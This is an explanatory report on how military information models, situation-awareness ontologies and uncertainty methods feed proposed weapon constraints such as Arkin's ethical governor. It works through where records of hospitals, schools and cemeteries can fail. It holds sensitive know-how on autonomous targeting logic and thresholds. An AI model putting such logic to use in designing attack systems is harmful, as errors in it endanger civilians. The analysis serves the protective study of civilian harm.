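Medical facilities have fields for occupied beds, patients waiting for surgery, arrivals, deaths and evacuations. A logistics officer can use these to decide where to send the next ambulance, but for a weapon constraint the most useful fact is that the building is a medical facility. The facility status record also has codes for usage, security and enemy activity. These might give a first hint that fighters are using the building, though a single code could not establish that a hospital has met the conditions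 for losing its protection.

The model records religion mainly as an affiliation, alongside nationality and ethnic group. Any object can have an affiliation, so a headquarters could record a religious one for a building. But Gerz's list includes no separate entity for schools, museums or places of worship, which have to fit under general codes for types of facility. A harbour has more than 40 fields, covering details such as tides, tugs and fresh water supplies. This difference makes sense because staff officers built the model to move and supply forces, but it means that a rule about places of worship depends on one general code that a busy clerk may not fill in.

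### Sources and dates

Steinberg's infon has no slot for the source of a statement, but JC3IEDM has an entity for it, called reporting data. This entity can record the reporting organisation, the type of source, the time of the report and the period for which the information holds. It also has three separate grades, for the source's reliability for intelligence purposes, the accuracy of the content, and the trustworthiness of the data for everyday operations.

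NATO intelligence officers conventionally grade sources from A (completely reliable) to F (impossible to judge), and information from 1 (confirmed) to 6 (impossible to judge). A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. Belief propagation requires likelihoods, so a designer has to decide how much a B2 report should change the odds. One designer might choose a likelihood ratio of 9 and another 4. With the prior of 0.2 from the missile battery example, the updated probabilities would be 0.69 and 0.50.

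Recording the source only partly prevents double counting. If a headquarters rewords an antenna's report, the database may show two reporting organisations for one observation. The MIP Information Model, which succeeded JC3IEDM, has metadata on both the reporter and the observer, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *The MIP Information Model* (2021). If both reports name the same antenna as the observer, software can count them once. This works only if the headquarters passes on the antenna's identity, which it may want to keep secret from allies.

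If nobody fills in the end of a record's period of validity, the record never expires, and an entry like Minab's "naval facility" could stay in use for years. A designer could set the software to ignore any building record older than, say, six months. That would remove some outdated entries, but also correct records of hospitals that haven't moved in decades.

### Rules of engagement and target lists

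The rule-of-engagement entity has a name of up to 50 characters, a description of up to 255 characters and the identity of the organisation that owns the rule. The description could read "Do not fire within 500 m of a hospital unless the brigade commander approves." Software can store that sentence, display it and send it to another headquarters, but the entity contains no formal condition that software could evaluate. A language model could draft such a condition from the sentence, though an officer would still have to check that the two meant the same thing.

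The links around the entity are more useful to a machine. Gerz's list includes records that connect a rule to a particular task and records that give the period in which it applies to a particular organisation. A program can therefore work out which rules bind a unit at a given time, but a person has to read the rules to find out what they require.

JC3IEDM has some executable rules, but they govern the data. Gerz gives an example in the Object Constraint Language, a notation for conditions that software can check automatically. It forbids hostility records for geographic or meteorological features, so nobody can label a hill or a cloud "hostile". The same notation could express a check on attacks, but the MIP wrote these rules to keep records well formed. A well-formed record can still wrongly describe a hospital as a barracks.

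The closest thing in the dictionary to a weapon constraint is a single code in an organisation's status record, which represents the "status of weapons employment constraint" for that organisation. Air-defence units commonly work under three such settings. "Weapons free" allows them to fire at anything not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at things identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A machine could apply these settings easily because they refer to the same identities as the hostility codes, but any mistake in those codes would also affect how it applied the settings.

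A candidate target list can name individual objects, such as one bridge, or whole types, such as all launchers of a certain model. Other records hold each entry's approval and priority. An officer who approves one bridge is deciding about a known place, but if the officer approves a type of launcher, the person or program that later classifies a truck as that type also decides that the approval covers it. The approval records have no field for reasons, so a program can check that somebody approved a target but not which facts they relied on.

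JC3IEDM can also represent the effects of an action. An effect record has codes for the effect's kind and severity, and it can include the number of objects of a given type that were affected or the proportion of a single object that was affected. For example, a planner could record that a strike destroyed two trucks.

### The MIP Information Model

The Object Management Group reported in 2009 that many national systems using JC3IEDM were proving "rigid and brittle", and that even small changes required constant negotiation. The MIP responded by rebuilding the model as the MIP Information Model (MIM). According to Fraunhofer FKIE, the German research institute that leads the maintenance team, the MIM replaces JC3IEDM and has about 2,300 object types, 500 actions and 400 code lists. Members meet for two weeks four times a year to decide on changes, and they test the model at annual NATO exercises.

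The MIM is a class model, a diagram-based description that programmers use to generate software. One of its tools converts it into an ontology in OWL 2 DL, a version of the Web Ontology Language designed so that software can always finish working out what follows from a set of statements. The conversion allows inference rules to be attached to the data, but it adds no new knowledge about schools or farmers.

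The Multilateral Interoperability Programme (MIP) describes itself in *What is the MIP Information Model?*, on its website, as a body of 24 nations, the European Defence Agency and NATO. It says the MIP Information Model (MIM) includes all the operational concepts of JC3IEDM. As of November 2026, the site lists open issues for version 5.4 of the model, so that is either the newest version or the next one.

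The MIM's formal standing in NATO is less clear than that of its predecessor, JC3IEDM, which has its own standardisation agreement. The programme has submitted a proposal to a NATO board for a new agreement, STANAG 5643, which recommends using the MIM to define how systems exchange information. This recommendation would encourage armies to share vocabulary without obliging them to fill in any particular field.

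Access to the MIM is also more restricted, because people outside the programme must apply to see it and may not share details of it without permission. This makes it harder for an independent lawyer to publish a check of whether the MIM's codes match the categories of the law of war.

### C2SIM and the Common Core Ontologies

C2SIM is a standard for exchanging orders and reports between command systems and simulations. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published it in 2020 to succeed two older standards, one for orders and one for setting up scenarios. Its core vocabulary is an ontology, which developers can extend for particular kinds of operation. C2SIM could be useful for testing weapon constraints because a simulation records whether each simulated person is a civilian. No such record exists on a real battlefield, so a constraint that works well in simulation may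 lack the information it needs in actual use.

The United States has taken a more general approach, starting from very broad categories. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is an upper-level ontology, meaning that its terms, such as "object", "process" and "role", apply in any field. Biologists and medical researchers adopted it widely before defence agencies did. The Common Core Ontologies (CCO) extend BFO with mid-level terms for things that many fields share, including facilities. Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, report that a working group in the US defence and intelligence community is building a National Security Ontology Foundry, a coordinated collection of ontologies with BFO and CCO as its baseline standards.

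BFO can represent changes in use because it treats a role as distinct from the thing that has it. A thing can gain or lose a role without physically changing. A database built this way could keep one record for a building in Minab and, once someone reported the change, end its role as part of a naval base and begin its role as a school.

The foundry is still under development, and other countries have made different choices. The British government has its own Information Exchange Standard, which is compatible with BFO in principle, though Dilworth and colleagues note that nobody has yet fully and formally aligned the two. NATO has separately identified a need for an upper ontology for defence and security. An allied force may therefore have to translate between several vocabularies for some time.

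### Shared terms and contradictory labels

Dilworth and colleagues collected more than 60 public ontologies related to defence and security and looked for overlaps by running a matching program called LogMap on 1,653 pairs. LogMap proposes mappings between a term in one ontology and a term in the other that has the same, a broader or a narrower meaning. It found no mappings for 1,006 pairs, or 61%. Another 213 pairs had exactly one, and only 95 had ten or more.

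Some of this mismatch is to be expected, since there is little reason for a vocabulary about malware to share terms with one about heating. The collection includes 15 cybersecurity ontologies and eight for smart homes, buildings and cities, but only four for situation awareness. But subject matter doesn't explain all of it, because LogMap also found no mapping in 39 of the 105 pairs of cybersecurity ontologies.

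The figures also depend on which program is used. For JC3IEDM and mIO!, an ontology for mobile phone services, LogMap proposed 234 mappings and another program, AML, proposed 34. One program found no mappings in the 1,006 pairs, but some of them may share terms that it missed.

JC3IEDM's ontology has 2,922 classes and no class-disjointness axioms. A disjointness axiom states that nothing can belong to both of two classes, such as "person" and "building". A reasoner, the software that draws inferences from an ontology, can detect conflicting labels only if the axioms rule out the combination. If one report classifies a building as a school, another classifies it as a naval facility, and no axiom rules out the combination, the reasoner infers that the building is both and reports no problem.

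The study shows how this can hide errors. Dilworth and colleagues merged pairs of ontologies using the proposed mappings, then ran reasoners to look for classes that could not have members without contradiction. About 70% of the classes had this problem when they merged the cybersecurity ontologies STIX and D3FEND, which have 26 disjointness axioms between them. The reasoners found no such classes when JC3IEDM was merged with each of its three partners.

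JC3IEDM's mappings were not necessarily better. A program called Matcha was the only one to propose 662 of the mappings between JC3IEDM and Brick, a vocabulary for describing buildings. The researchers estimated that only about 2% of these were correct, yet the reasoner found no contradictory classes. The missing axioms probably explain only part of this. The test checked for contradictions among classes, but many mappings between the two ontologies join individual values instead (43 of LogMap's 49 did).

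If an OWL ontology represents the hostility codes "friend" and "hostile" as individuals, its designer has to state that they differ, because OWL allows one thing to have two names. An axiom about classes won't do this. The JC3IEDM ontology has 4,088 individuals, which probably include many of its code values. Suppose a designer states that each vehicle has only one hostility status, but not that "friend" and "hostile" differ. If one headquarters reports a truck as "friend" and another reports it as "hostile", the reasoner will infer that the two codes are names for the same status.

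A programmer can avoid this with an ordinary database query that looks for conflicting codes, or with a check in the Object Constraint Language, but someone still has to decide which labels conflict. A truck can't be both "friend" and "hostile" at the same time, but a building may be both a "school" and a "barracks", because soldiers can move into one wing while lessons continue in the other. A disjointness axiom for "school" and "barracks" would make the software treat two true reports as an error.

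## How do situation-awareness ontologies turn reports into relations?

A ground sensor reports three wheeled vehicles heading due east at 25 km/h. The report doesn't show whether they are a threat, a convoy or civilians. VIStology's *Situation Awareness & Command and Control*, an undated web page by an American software company, uses this example to explain why commanders need more than a map of objects. To interpret the report, they need to know how the vehicles relate to the mission, the terrain, civilians and enemy forces, but sensors don't measure those relations. A headquarters can record the relations in an information model like JC3IEDM once someone has worked them out, whereas a situation-awareness ontology, combined with rules, lets software infer them.

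### The core ontology and the two tanks

In 2003 Christopher Matheus, Mieczyslaw Kokar and Kenneth Baclawski published *A Core Ontology for Situation Awareness*, which defines a small set of general classes that developers can extend to tanks, ships or warehouses. In this ontology, a situation consists of objects, relations among them, and goals. An object can be physical, like a tank, or abstract, like a platoon. A goal is what the user is trying to find out or achieve.

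Positions and relations change, so the ontology records a tank's position as a "property value", which gives both the value and its certainty as functions of time. An "event notice" reports what a source observed at a stated time, and each new notice about the tank's position creates a new property value. Earlier values stay in the record, so software can still look up where the tank was an hour ago.

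The three researchers illustrate this with tanks and the relation "in range of", which software derives from the tanks' positions and the type of weapon. In readable form the rule is roughly:

> If *a* carries a weapon of type *w*,
> and *w* has a maximum range of *r* metres,
> and the distance from *a* to *b* is at most *r* metres,
> then *b* is in range of *a*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tank A is standing still and its gun reaches 3,000 metres. A notice at 14:00 puts tank B 2,100 metres east and 2,800 metres north of A, which is 3,500 metres away and out of range. The notice also gives B's course as straight towards A at 10 metres per second, so the software will infer that B is in range at 14:00:50, even if no further notice has arrived. If a late notice then shows that B stopped at 14:00:20, the software has to withdraw the "in range" relation, because B is still 3,300 metres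 away.

The relation came from two positions, a velocity and an entry about a gun, although nobody reported that B was in range of A. It holds in one direction only, so if B's gun reaches just 2,000 metres, B can be in range of A while A is not in range of B. The rule has no terrain condition, so B counts as in range even when a ridge is in the way.

### The dog, the cat and the neighbour

Kokar, Matheus and Baclawski later built a more ambitious vocabulary, the Situation Theory Ontology. The research report *Situational Behavior Modeling* (VIStology, 2009) describes it as a version of Devlin's situation theory in OWL, the Web Ontology Language. The ontology stores facts as units called infons. It also treats a situation as an object in its own right, which can have a time, a place and a type, such as "chase".

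In the report's worked example, a dog, Rex, is running after a cat, Fluffy, in an apartment. The software receives their positions and velocities and infers that Rex is near Fluffy and moving in Fluffy's direction. From those two relations, it infers that Rex is chasing Fluffy. Under a further rule, a dog threatens a cat if it is chasing the cat and is not friendly towards it. If Rex is friendly, the software infers that the two are playing.

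Both versions have the same positions and velocities. A single infon about friendliness distinguishes the threat from the game, and somebody has to supply it. The cat's owner could get it from the neighbour who owns Rex, but at a military checkpoint there is often nobody to ask. A car driving quickly towards the soldiers produces the same track whether the driver is attacking or late for work.

The conclusions also depend on who draws them. The cat's owner concludes that Fluffy is in danger, while a mouse in the apartment concludes from the same chase that it is safe from the cat for now.

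### Storing "not a threat"

The Situation Theory Ontology keeps the polarity of Devlin's infon, the final 1 or 0 that records whether the relation holds. VIStology's example of polarity 0 is that Rex is not friendly towards Fluffy. In the same format, (threatens, vehicle 7, convoy, 0) means that vehicle 7 does not threaten the convoy. This is useful because a plain list of threats can't distinguish a vehicle that a patrol has searched and cleared from one that nobody has looked at.

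| Stored with polarity 1? | Stored with polarity 0? | What is on record about vehicle 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It threatens the convoy |
| No | Yes | It does not threaten the convoy |
| No | No | Nothing either way |
| Yes | Yes | Two conflicting findings |

A program benefits from this only if its queries specify polarity. VIStology's sample query checks whether the knowledge base contains a "threaten" infon with polarity 1 and returns yes or no. A "no" covers both the second and third rows of the table, so a program must also check for polarity 0 to determine whether someone has cleared the vehicle. If a programmer leaves polarity out of the query, the stored finding that vehicle 7 is *not* a threat will match, and the query will return yes.

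The fourth row also needs attention because the ontology stores each infon as a separate item with its own polarity. Two opposite infons are therefore not a logical contradiction unless someone adds a rule that makes them one. As an alternative, OWL 2, the 2009 version of the language, lets a designer state directly that a relation does not hold between two things. A reasoner will then report an inconsistency if the ontology also contains a statement that the relation holds.

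A polarity of 1 or 0 is also too coarse to show a threat growing. In VIStology's example, Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1990, first with accusations about debts and oil and later with troops along the border. "Iraq threatens Kuwait" was true throughout, but an invasion was much more likely once the troops were there. VIStology therefore extended the ontology with state diagrams, in which a situation moves from one type to another as events occur, so that software can track a situation much as it tracks an aircraft.

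### Why the rules had to go outside OWL

The first version of OWL had no variables. To express the rule about threats in OWL alone, VIStology had to define a class of cats that Rex is chasing, a class of cats with which Rex is unfriendly, and a class of cats that Rex threatens. It could then state that any cat in the first two classes is also in the third. A second dog would need three more classes. In a rule language with variables, a single sentence covers every pair of animals:

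> If *x* is near *y* and *x* is moving in the direction of *y*, then *x* is chasing *y*.

OWL 2 removed part of this limitation. It can express a chain of relations, such as a parent's brother being an uncle, but it still can't express the chasing rule, in which two relations between the same pair imply a third. It also can't calculate the distance between two tanks from their coordinates. Developers therefore keep the vocabulary in OWL and write many of the rules in a companion language.

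The Situation Theory Ontology treats some classes as members of other classes, which only OWL Full, the most expressive level of OWL, allows. No program can be guaranteed to finish working out everything that follows from a set of OWL Full statements. VIStology's reasoner, BaseVISor, handled only a subset of OWL. Such a program may miss a valid conclusion. If it fails to infer that a building is a medical unit, a rule that protects medical units will not apply to that building.

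A bad rule is more dangerous when it has variables, because it applies to every case that fits. VIStology gives a second way to infer a chase: if one species preys on another, and an animal of the first species sees an animal of the second, then the first is chasing the second. This rule infers what a particular animal is doing from a generalisation about its species. It doesn't require either animal to move, so a dog lying on a sofa can satisfy it. A military equivalent would be a rule that members of a certain armed group attack any soldiers they see. Software with that rule would report an attack whenever a member of the group saw a patrol. When VIStology gave BaseVISor the facts about Rex and added that Rex could see Fluffy, the software derived the chase. This confirms that it applied the rule as written, but doesn't show whether the rule is true of dogs.

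### Someone has to ask

In 2005 Matheus, Kokar and colleagues, some of them at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, described a working prototype called SAWA, the Situation Awareness Assistant. Users first wrote an ontology and rules for their field. The software then collected and stored event notices, monitored for particular relations and displayed the results. The team demonstrated it on a military supply scenario.

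SAWA could not monitor every possible relation. The number of pairs to check grows quickly as objects are added, and the number of relations is unlimited because a designer can always define another, such as "within 400 metres of" or "upwind of". The team concluded that the general problem was intractable and that users had to narrow it down. In SAWA, the user states a goal as a standing question, such as whether a unit has the parts it needs, and the software monitors only the relations relevant to that question.

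The Situation Theory Ontology has the same arrangement under another name, treating a user's query as an "utterance situation" that must point to at least one object of interest. VIStology hoped to derive the other relevant objects from there. *Inference-Based Information Relevance Reasoning Method in Situation Assessment*, by Lu and Kokar, continues this work. VIStology describes the aim as a knowledge base that returns exactly the facts that bear on a question, along with the derivation that makes them relevant.

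That works well for supplies, but it can leave out facts needed to protect civilians. Suppose a commander asks which enemy vehicles are in range of the convoy. The software derives the answer from positions, weapon types and affiliations. A school 80 metres from one of the vehicles does not affect the answer, so by this standard it is irrelevant. The same database may hold a complete and correct record of the school, but the software never derives the relation "near a school" because nobody asked for it, so a weapon constraint that depends on that relation is not triggered.

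In this case, a designer can fix the problem by adding a second standing question, so that for every proposed attack the system also checks which protected objects lie within 500 metres of the target. With 2,000 buildings on file, that takes 2,000 distance calculations, which is trivial for a computer. The ontology could also make the school the object of interest, so that anything endangering it becomes relevant, including the drone that is about to fire. But the designer has to think of each protective question beforehand. A question about schools won't bring up a crowd waiting for food at a crossroads, and a question about crowds will find that crowd only if someone has reported it.

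### What a missing fact means

OWL follows the open-world assumption, so it treats a statement missing from the knowledge base as unknown, whereas an ordinary database query usually follows the closed-world assumption and treats it as false. The closed-world assumption works for an airline, because a passenger whose name isn't on the list for a flight has no seat. It works less well for a battlefield, because nobody has a complete list of who is there.

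Suppose a drone's camera picks out three people in a truck, and the knowledge base lists all three as combatants. An OWL reasoner won't infer that everyone in the truck is a combatant, since there could be a fourth person under the tarpaulin. It would also need a statement that these three are the only people in the truck. A database query for non-combatants in the truck would return nothing, which a careless programmer might take to mean that everyone on board is a combatant.

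The open-world assumption doesn't prevent an attack on its own, however. As with a blank hostility code, the outcome depends on how the rule is worded. The hospital rule could take either of these forms:

> Forbid the attack if a hospital is known to be within 500 metres.
>
> Permit the attack only if it is known that no hospital is within 500 metres.

If the hospital isn't in the records, the first version lets the drone fire under either assumption. The second version stops it under the open-world assumption, because the reasoner can't prove that there is no hospital. It also stops the drone nearly everywhere else. To prove that no hospital is nearby, the reasoner needs a statement such as "this list contains every hospital in the district", which a person has to vouch for. A clinic that opened in a basement last week would make the statement false. So a designer has to choose between a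 weapon that seldom fires and one that relies on somebody's assurance that a list is complete, and commanders will probably press for the latter.

### Three conditions at 0.9

The core ontology can record certainty, but SAWA gave every relation it derived a certainty of 1.0. The software therefore presented its conclusions as facts, even if the reports behind them were doubtful.

Suppose a truck counts as a threat to the convoy if it is a rocket launcher, belongs to the enemy and is within 3 kilometres, and each condition has a probability of 0.9. SAWA would report the threat with a probability of 1.0, but without information about how the conditions are related, a designer can say only that the probability of all three holding is between 0.7 and 0.9. In 100 such cases, each condition fails in 10. If the failures always occur in the same 10 cases, all three conditions hold in the other 90,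 so the probability is 0.9. If the failures never coincide, they rule out 30 cases, and the probability is 0.7. If the conditions are independent, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

The range widens as rules get longer. The probability that ten conditions are all true, if each has a probability of 0.9, can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, or about 0.35 if they are independent. The calculation also assumes that the rule never fails. If only 80% of trucks that meet all three conditions are threats, the probability in the independent case is about 0.58, plus any chance that the truck is a threat for some other reason.

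VIStology considered several ways to represent uncertainty. It rejected turning probabilities into logical statements and reasoning about those, because no procedure could be guaranteed to decide every question. It also considered Bayesian networks, which link uncertain statements in a graph and need initial probabilities. VIStology proposed deriving the graph from the ontology and rules and adjusting the probabilities through machine learning, but left open where the initial probabilities would come from.

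The best-known language for probabilistic ontologies is probably PR-OWL, by Paulo Costa and Kathryn Laskey, which extends OWL with reusable fragments of a Bayesian network. One fragment might define how a vehicle's hostility depends on its type, its heading and the side that owns it. When 30 vehicles appear, the software makes 30 copies of the fragment and links them to whatever the vehicles have in common, such as a headquarters. This lets it handle situations that nobody built a network for in advance. But an error in the fragment, such as too high a probability that a pickup truck is hostile, affects every pickup truck.

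Another option is Dempster-Shafer theory, the source of the belief functions used in threat assessment. Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that its standard rule for combining sources can go badly wrong when they conflict. To adapt his example, suppose one analyst assigns a probability of 0.99 to a building being a barracks and 0.01 to it being a warehouse, while another assigns 0.99 to a school and 0.01 to a warehouse. The combination rule discards every pairing in which the analysts disagree, which leaves only the warehouse. It therefore assigns the warehouse a probability of 1, even though both analysts considered it very unlikely, and a rule about schools doesn't apply.

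A common fix is to give each source less weight. If the software leaves 10% of each analyst's belief uncommitted, the same rule gives about 0.47 to "barracks", 0.47 to "school" and 0.01 to "warehouse", with 0.05 still uncommitted. This describes the disagreement much better, but the 10% is a judgement about how far to trust the analysts.

VIStology acknowledges that rules that need every condition to hold are also brittle, because a rule with ten conditions produces no result if one fact is missing. It planned to let its software recognise partial matches. A partial match errs on the side of caution when the rule concludes "this may be a hospital", but when the rule concludes "hostile", the software could classify a man with a shovel by a road at night as someone planting a bomb, although nobody has seen any explosives.

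### What newer systems have tested

VIStology states on its web page that none of its papers on situation awareness reports an evaluation. Much of the later work also shows only that a design can run. Pai, Yang and Chung (2017) joined a situation-awareness ontology to two others, one for military scenarios and one for managing battles. They wrote pieces of doctrine as if-then rules and showed that the approach was feasible by running a single scenario, which can't provide an error rate.

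*An Ontology-driven Dynamic Knowledge Base for Uninhabited Ground Vehicles* (Win, Walters and colleagues, 2026) describes the most concrete recent test. In a model town measuring 6 metres by 2 metres, four small robots used a shared vocabulary based on Basic Formal Ontology and the Common Core Ontologies. Their mission was to find a hazard that threatened a nearby airfield. Two explored the town, and the other two went to verify what the first pair found. A human operator could watch but took no part.

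Before the mission, the team gave each robot a list of known harmless objects. When a robot's camera detected something, the software compared it with the list, and a Bayesian network estimated the probability that it was a listed object. If the object was not on the list, the network checked for a weapon and a person to operate it, and classed the object as a hazard if it found both.

In the run that Win and colleagues describe, an explorer robot matched a boat in the port to a listed boat with a probability of 0.68, and two people beside it to listed people with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.74. It later found an unlisted Humvee with a mounted grenade launcher and a soldier, which the network classed as a hazard with a probability of 0.98. A second robot verified this 74 seconds later, and all four robots updated their records.

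The run showed that small robots can fill and share an ontology-based record during a mission, using onboard computers. It provides much less evidence about whether the labels are reliable. Win and colleagues repeated the mission several times but reported no error rates. They also placed civilian figures in the town but did not report how the software classified them.

The "hazard" label also rests on a weak relation. The database links the soldier, the launcher and the Humvee to the same image, and the network treats a person and a weapon together as evidence of danger. It has no evidence that this person operates that weapon, or for whom. It would treat an unlisted night watchman with a rifle the same way. The list can lead to the opposite mistake, because the known boat still counts as harmless if an enemy has stolen it.

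*A scalable ontology-driven architecture for situational awareness and decision support* (2026), published online in April in the Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation, describes a design for a much larger system. It puts an ontology at the centre of a command system and keeps the data, reasoning and analytics in separate layers, partly so that people can trace a conclusion back to its sources. The design has not been tested. The abstract presents the design rather than performance results, and outlines how others might evaluate it later, in linked simulations or with C2SIM.

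A more basic problem is that much of what people know about a place is in ordinary prose. Language models could help with this. *Enabling Transparent Cyber Threat Intelligence Combining Large Language Models and Domain Ontologies* (2025) applies one to computer security. The model receives the ontology's vocabulary, some earlier examples and strict instructions, and turns descriptions of events into a graph of objects and relations. The instructions address mistakes from early experiments, in which the model produced malformed identifiers, used the wrong relations and put values of the wrong type into fields.

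Software can catch many mistakes of that kind, and newer models probably make fewer of them. A false or incomplete statement in the correct format is harder to catch. Suppose an aid worker writes that "families have moved into the old barracks on Mill Road". One model might record that families are living in the building, while another might record only that the building is a barracks. Both entries are well formed and come from the message, but the second leaves out the families. A standing query for civilians near a target would find the families through the first entry, even though no clerk had typed them into a database.

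## How have proposed weapon constraints used the battlefield picture?

Arkin's ethical governor is probably the best-known design for checking attacks against recorded facts. His laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in 2009 and tested it on a simulated drone. The governor sits between the software that chooses the drone's actions and the controls that execute them. It can allow an attack, change the weapon or aiming point, or stop the attack, but it never proposes one.

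### What goes into the governor

The governor has four inputs. The drone's control software sends the proposed action, such as a missile launch against a convoy. The perception software reports what it has detected and with what certainty. A store of constraints supplies the law of war from long-term memory and the mission's rules of engagement from short-term memory. The US military's data network, the Global Information Grid, can add intelligence from elsewhere.

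JC3IEDM can store a rule of engagement only as a sentence. A constraint in the governor has both a sentence for people to read and a formula for the machine to test, so somebody has to check that the two match. The constraint also has a field that marks it as a prohibition or an obligation, and a switch that turns it on or off.

The governor receives each detection as a class and a certainty, such as (combatant, 0.85). Before the mission, planners set a certainty threshold for each class. If the threshold for "combatant" is 0.8, this detection passes, and the governor then treats it the same as a detection at 0.99.

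A high probability threshold doesn't always make the drone more cautious. A threshold of 0.9 for "combatant" makes it hold its fire in doubtful cases. But the same threshold for "hospital" can allow an attack on a building with a 0.6 chance of being a hospital, because the building doesn't count as one. Separate thresholds let planners set the one for hospitals much lower, but they have to recognize the need to do so.

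A component called the evidence generator turns all this into assertions, such as "the target is within the kill zone", and posts them on a "blackboard", a shared memory that the rule-checking software reads. It recalculates the assertions each time the control software proposes an action, so they reflect any change in the inputs, but the inputs themselves can be out of date. The designers also left open how the governor would combine outside intelligence with the drone's own detections, and a report counted twice could cause errors at that step.

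### Prohibitions and obligations

The rule-checking software applies the prohibitions first. If any of them is true, it suppresses the attack and tells the planning software which constraint was responsible. Otherwise it goes on to the obligations, and at least one of those must be true. With D for "the target is discriminated" (identified with enough certainty), F for prohibitions and O for obligations, an attack goes forward if

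> D and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ)

An attack has to pass all of the tests, so their order doesn't affect the answer. The important rule is that no obligation can outweigh a prohibition. An attack that passes can still be cancelled after its expected harm is calculated.

The obligations limit attacks because the governor permits only those that the rules of engagement require. If the rules require attacks on convoys and don't mention groups of soldiers on foot, the drone may not attack the soldiers, however certain their identification is.

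The constraints depend entirely on D. Their designers acknowledged making a major assumption that machines would discriminate targets accurately, and measure their own uncertainty, despite the fog of war. They studied how to act ethically on that information, not how to produce it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects better sensors and faster merging of data from many sources to help, but he still lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

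### The funeral in the cemetery

In one simulated test, the drone finds a muster (an assembled group) of enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone, an area where its orders allow attacks. The control software proposes to attack, and the governor refuses. The assertions on the blackboard included these four:

| Assertion | JDL level | What software needs to establish it |
|---|---|---|
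| The target is discriminated | 1 | A label for the target, with enough certainty |
| The target is a muster | 1 | A label for the group, treated as one object |
| The target is within the kill zone | 2 (geometry only) | A position and a boundary that planners drew |
| The target is near a cultural landmark | 2 (distance only) | Two positions and a label for the landmark |

The level for "muster" is debatable. Inferring from the soldiers' spacing and movements that they had assembled as a unit would be situation assessment. But here "muster" is one of the kinds of target the drone may attack, alongside "tank" and "small convoy", so it functions as an object label. Being inside a zone or near a landmark is a relation, which puts it at level 2, but software can calculate it from positions, as with the truck and the hospital. None of the four assertions predicts anything or describes what the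 people are doing.

The constraint that stopped the attack reads:

> TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

This prohibition depends on where people are, not on whether they are attending a funeral. If the same mourners held the ceremony in a field two kilometres away, still inside the kill zone, the prohibition would not apply. A mortar crew firing from between the graves would have the same protection as the mourners there.

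The constraint covers the cemetery only because someone classed it as a cultural landmark. The constraint's written description refers to historic monuments and to buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and charity. A clerk could reasonably have coded a village graveyard as open ground, and then there would have been no landmark near the drone. The formula also protects more than the description does, because it forbids attacks on anything near cultural property and not just on the property itself, but someone has to decide what distance counts as near.

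### What a missing fact does

If the cemetery is missing from the data, the prohibition is false, as with the unrecorded hospital, and the governor goes on to its next test. This happens because its logic has only true and false, with no third value for things nobody has checked.

Other gaps in the data have different effects. The table assumes that the mission's orders call for attacks on musters.

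| Assertion missing from the blackboard | Result |
|---|---|
| The target is discriminated | No attack |
| The target is a muster | No attack, because no obligation applies |
| The target is within the kill zone | Depends on the wording |
| The target is near a cultural landmark | The attack goes on to the harm calculation |

The kill-zone rule forbids attacks outside the mission's boundaries. A programmer would probably choose the safer wording, "not within the kill zone", without much thought, because the drone can track its own position and planners have drawn the whole boundary, whereas nobody has drawn a complete map of things worth protecting.

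The governor handles missing information about the target well but missing information about the surroundings badly. The harm calculation may catch some of what the prohibitions miss, but it also can't include people in a building that the governor has no record of.

The open-world assumption offers a way out in principle, since it keeps "unknown" apart from "false", but proving that no protected site exists is rarely possible. A designer could ask for less:

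> Permit the attack only if someone has searched the area within 500 metres of the target in the past week and found no protected site.

A record of a search is a positive fact that a clerk can enter and a program can test. The drawback is that the drone refuses many attacks that would not have harmed anything protected. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 attacks are proposed on correctly identified enemies, and 100 of them are within 500 metres of a protected site. The database lists the site in 80 of those 100 cases, and a search finds nine out of ten of the unlisted sites.

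| | Original rule | Search required, half of areas searched | Search required, 90% of areas searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks permitted | 920 | 451 | 812 |
| Permitted near a protected site | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Refused with no protected site nearby | 0 | 450 | 90 |

With half of the areas searched, the new rule prevents 19 attacks near protected sites and needlessly refuses 450 others, or about 24 for each one it prevents. At 90% coverage the ratio falls to about five. It therefore depends mostly on how many people and aircraft an army assigns to searching. The figures assume that searches are spread evenly. In practice, coverage is likely to be worst where the front has just moved, which is also where commanders will most want to fire.

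Arkin gives a reason for accepting such refusals. A soldier who hesitates may die, but a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when identification is uncertain. This argument is persuasive for a drone hunting alone but less so for one covering a platoon under attack. The governor's design also allows for tactics that make a doubtful identification more certain, such as taking another look. The same tactics could be used to search the surroundings, which would turn many refusals into delays. But a drone holds its fire or looks again only if it registers uncertainty, and under the original rule an unrecorded cemetery creates none.

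Arkin argues more broadly that machines need only behave better than soldiers do. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Software without anger or a wish for revenge would remove some causes of such conduct. It would do less to prevent cases like Kunduz and Minab, where the published accounts point to outdated or inaccessible records.

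### Checking the order before launch

The governor checks an attack just before it happens. Staff can also check a mission order before the vehicle leaves. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a method for this, the Mission Execution Ontology, which the US Naval Postgraduate School and the arms manufacturer Raytheon worked on together.

The method breaks a mission into phases, such as "launch", "go to the sailor", "track the sailor until safe" and "return". Each phase can end in success, failure or exception, and each ending leads to another phase or to the end of the mission. "Exception" means that the vehicle has broken an ethical constraint or is about to. It is separate from failure because an impending violation often needs a different response from a failure such as a dead engine.

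The researchers chose this simplicity deliberately. In the 1990s the school's underwater robot Phoenix used a more expressive logic, meant to imitate a submarine commander's reasoning, and they found that they could not in general prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used plain flow charts and checked every possible outcome. A mission of eight phases with three possible endings each and no loops has at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences of outcomes, which a computer can check in an instant. Later versions allow loops if the designer adds a time limit.

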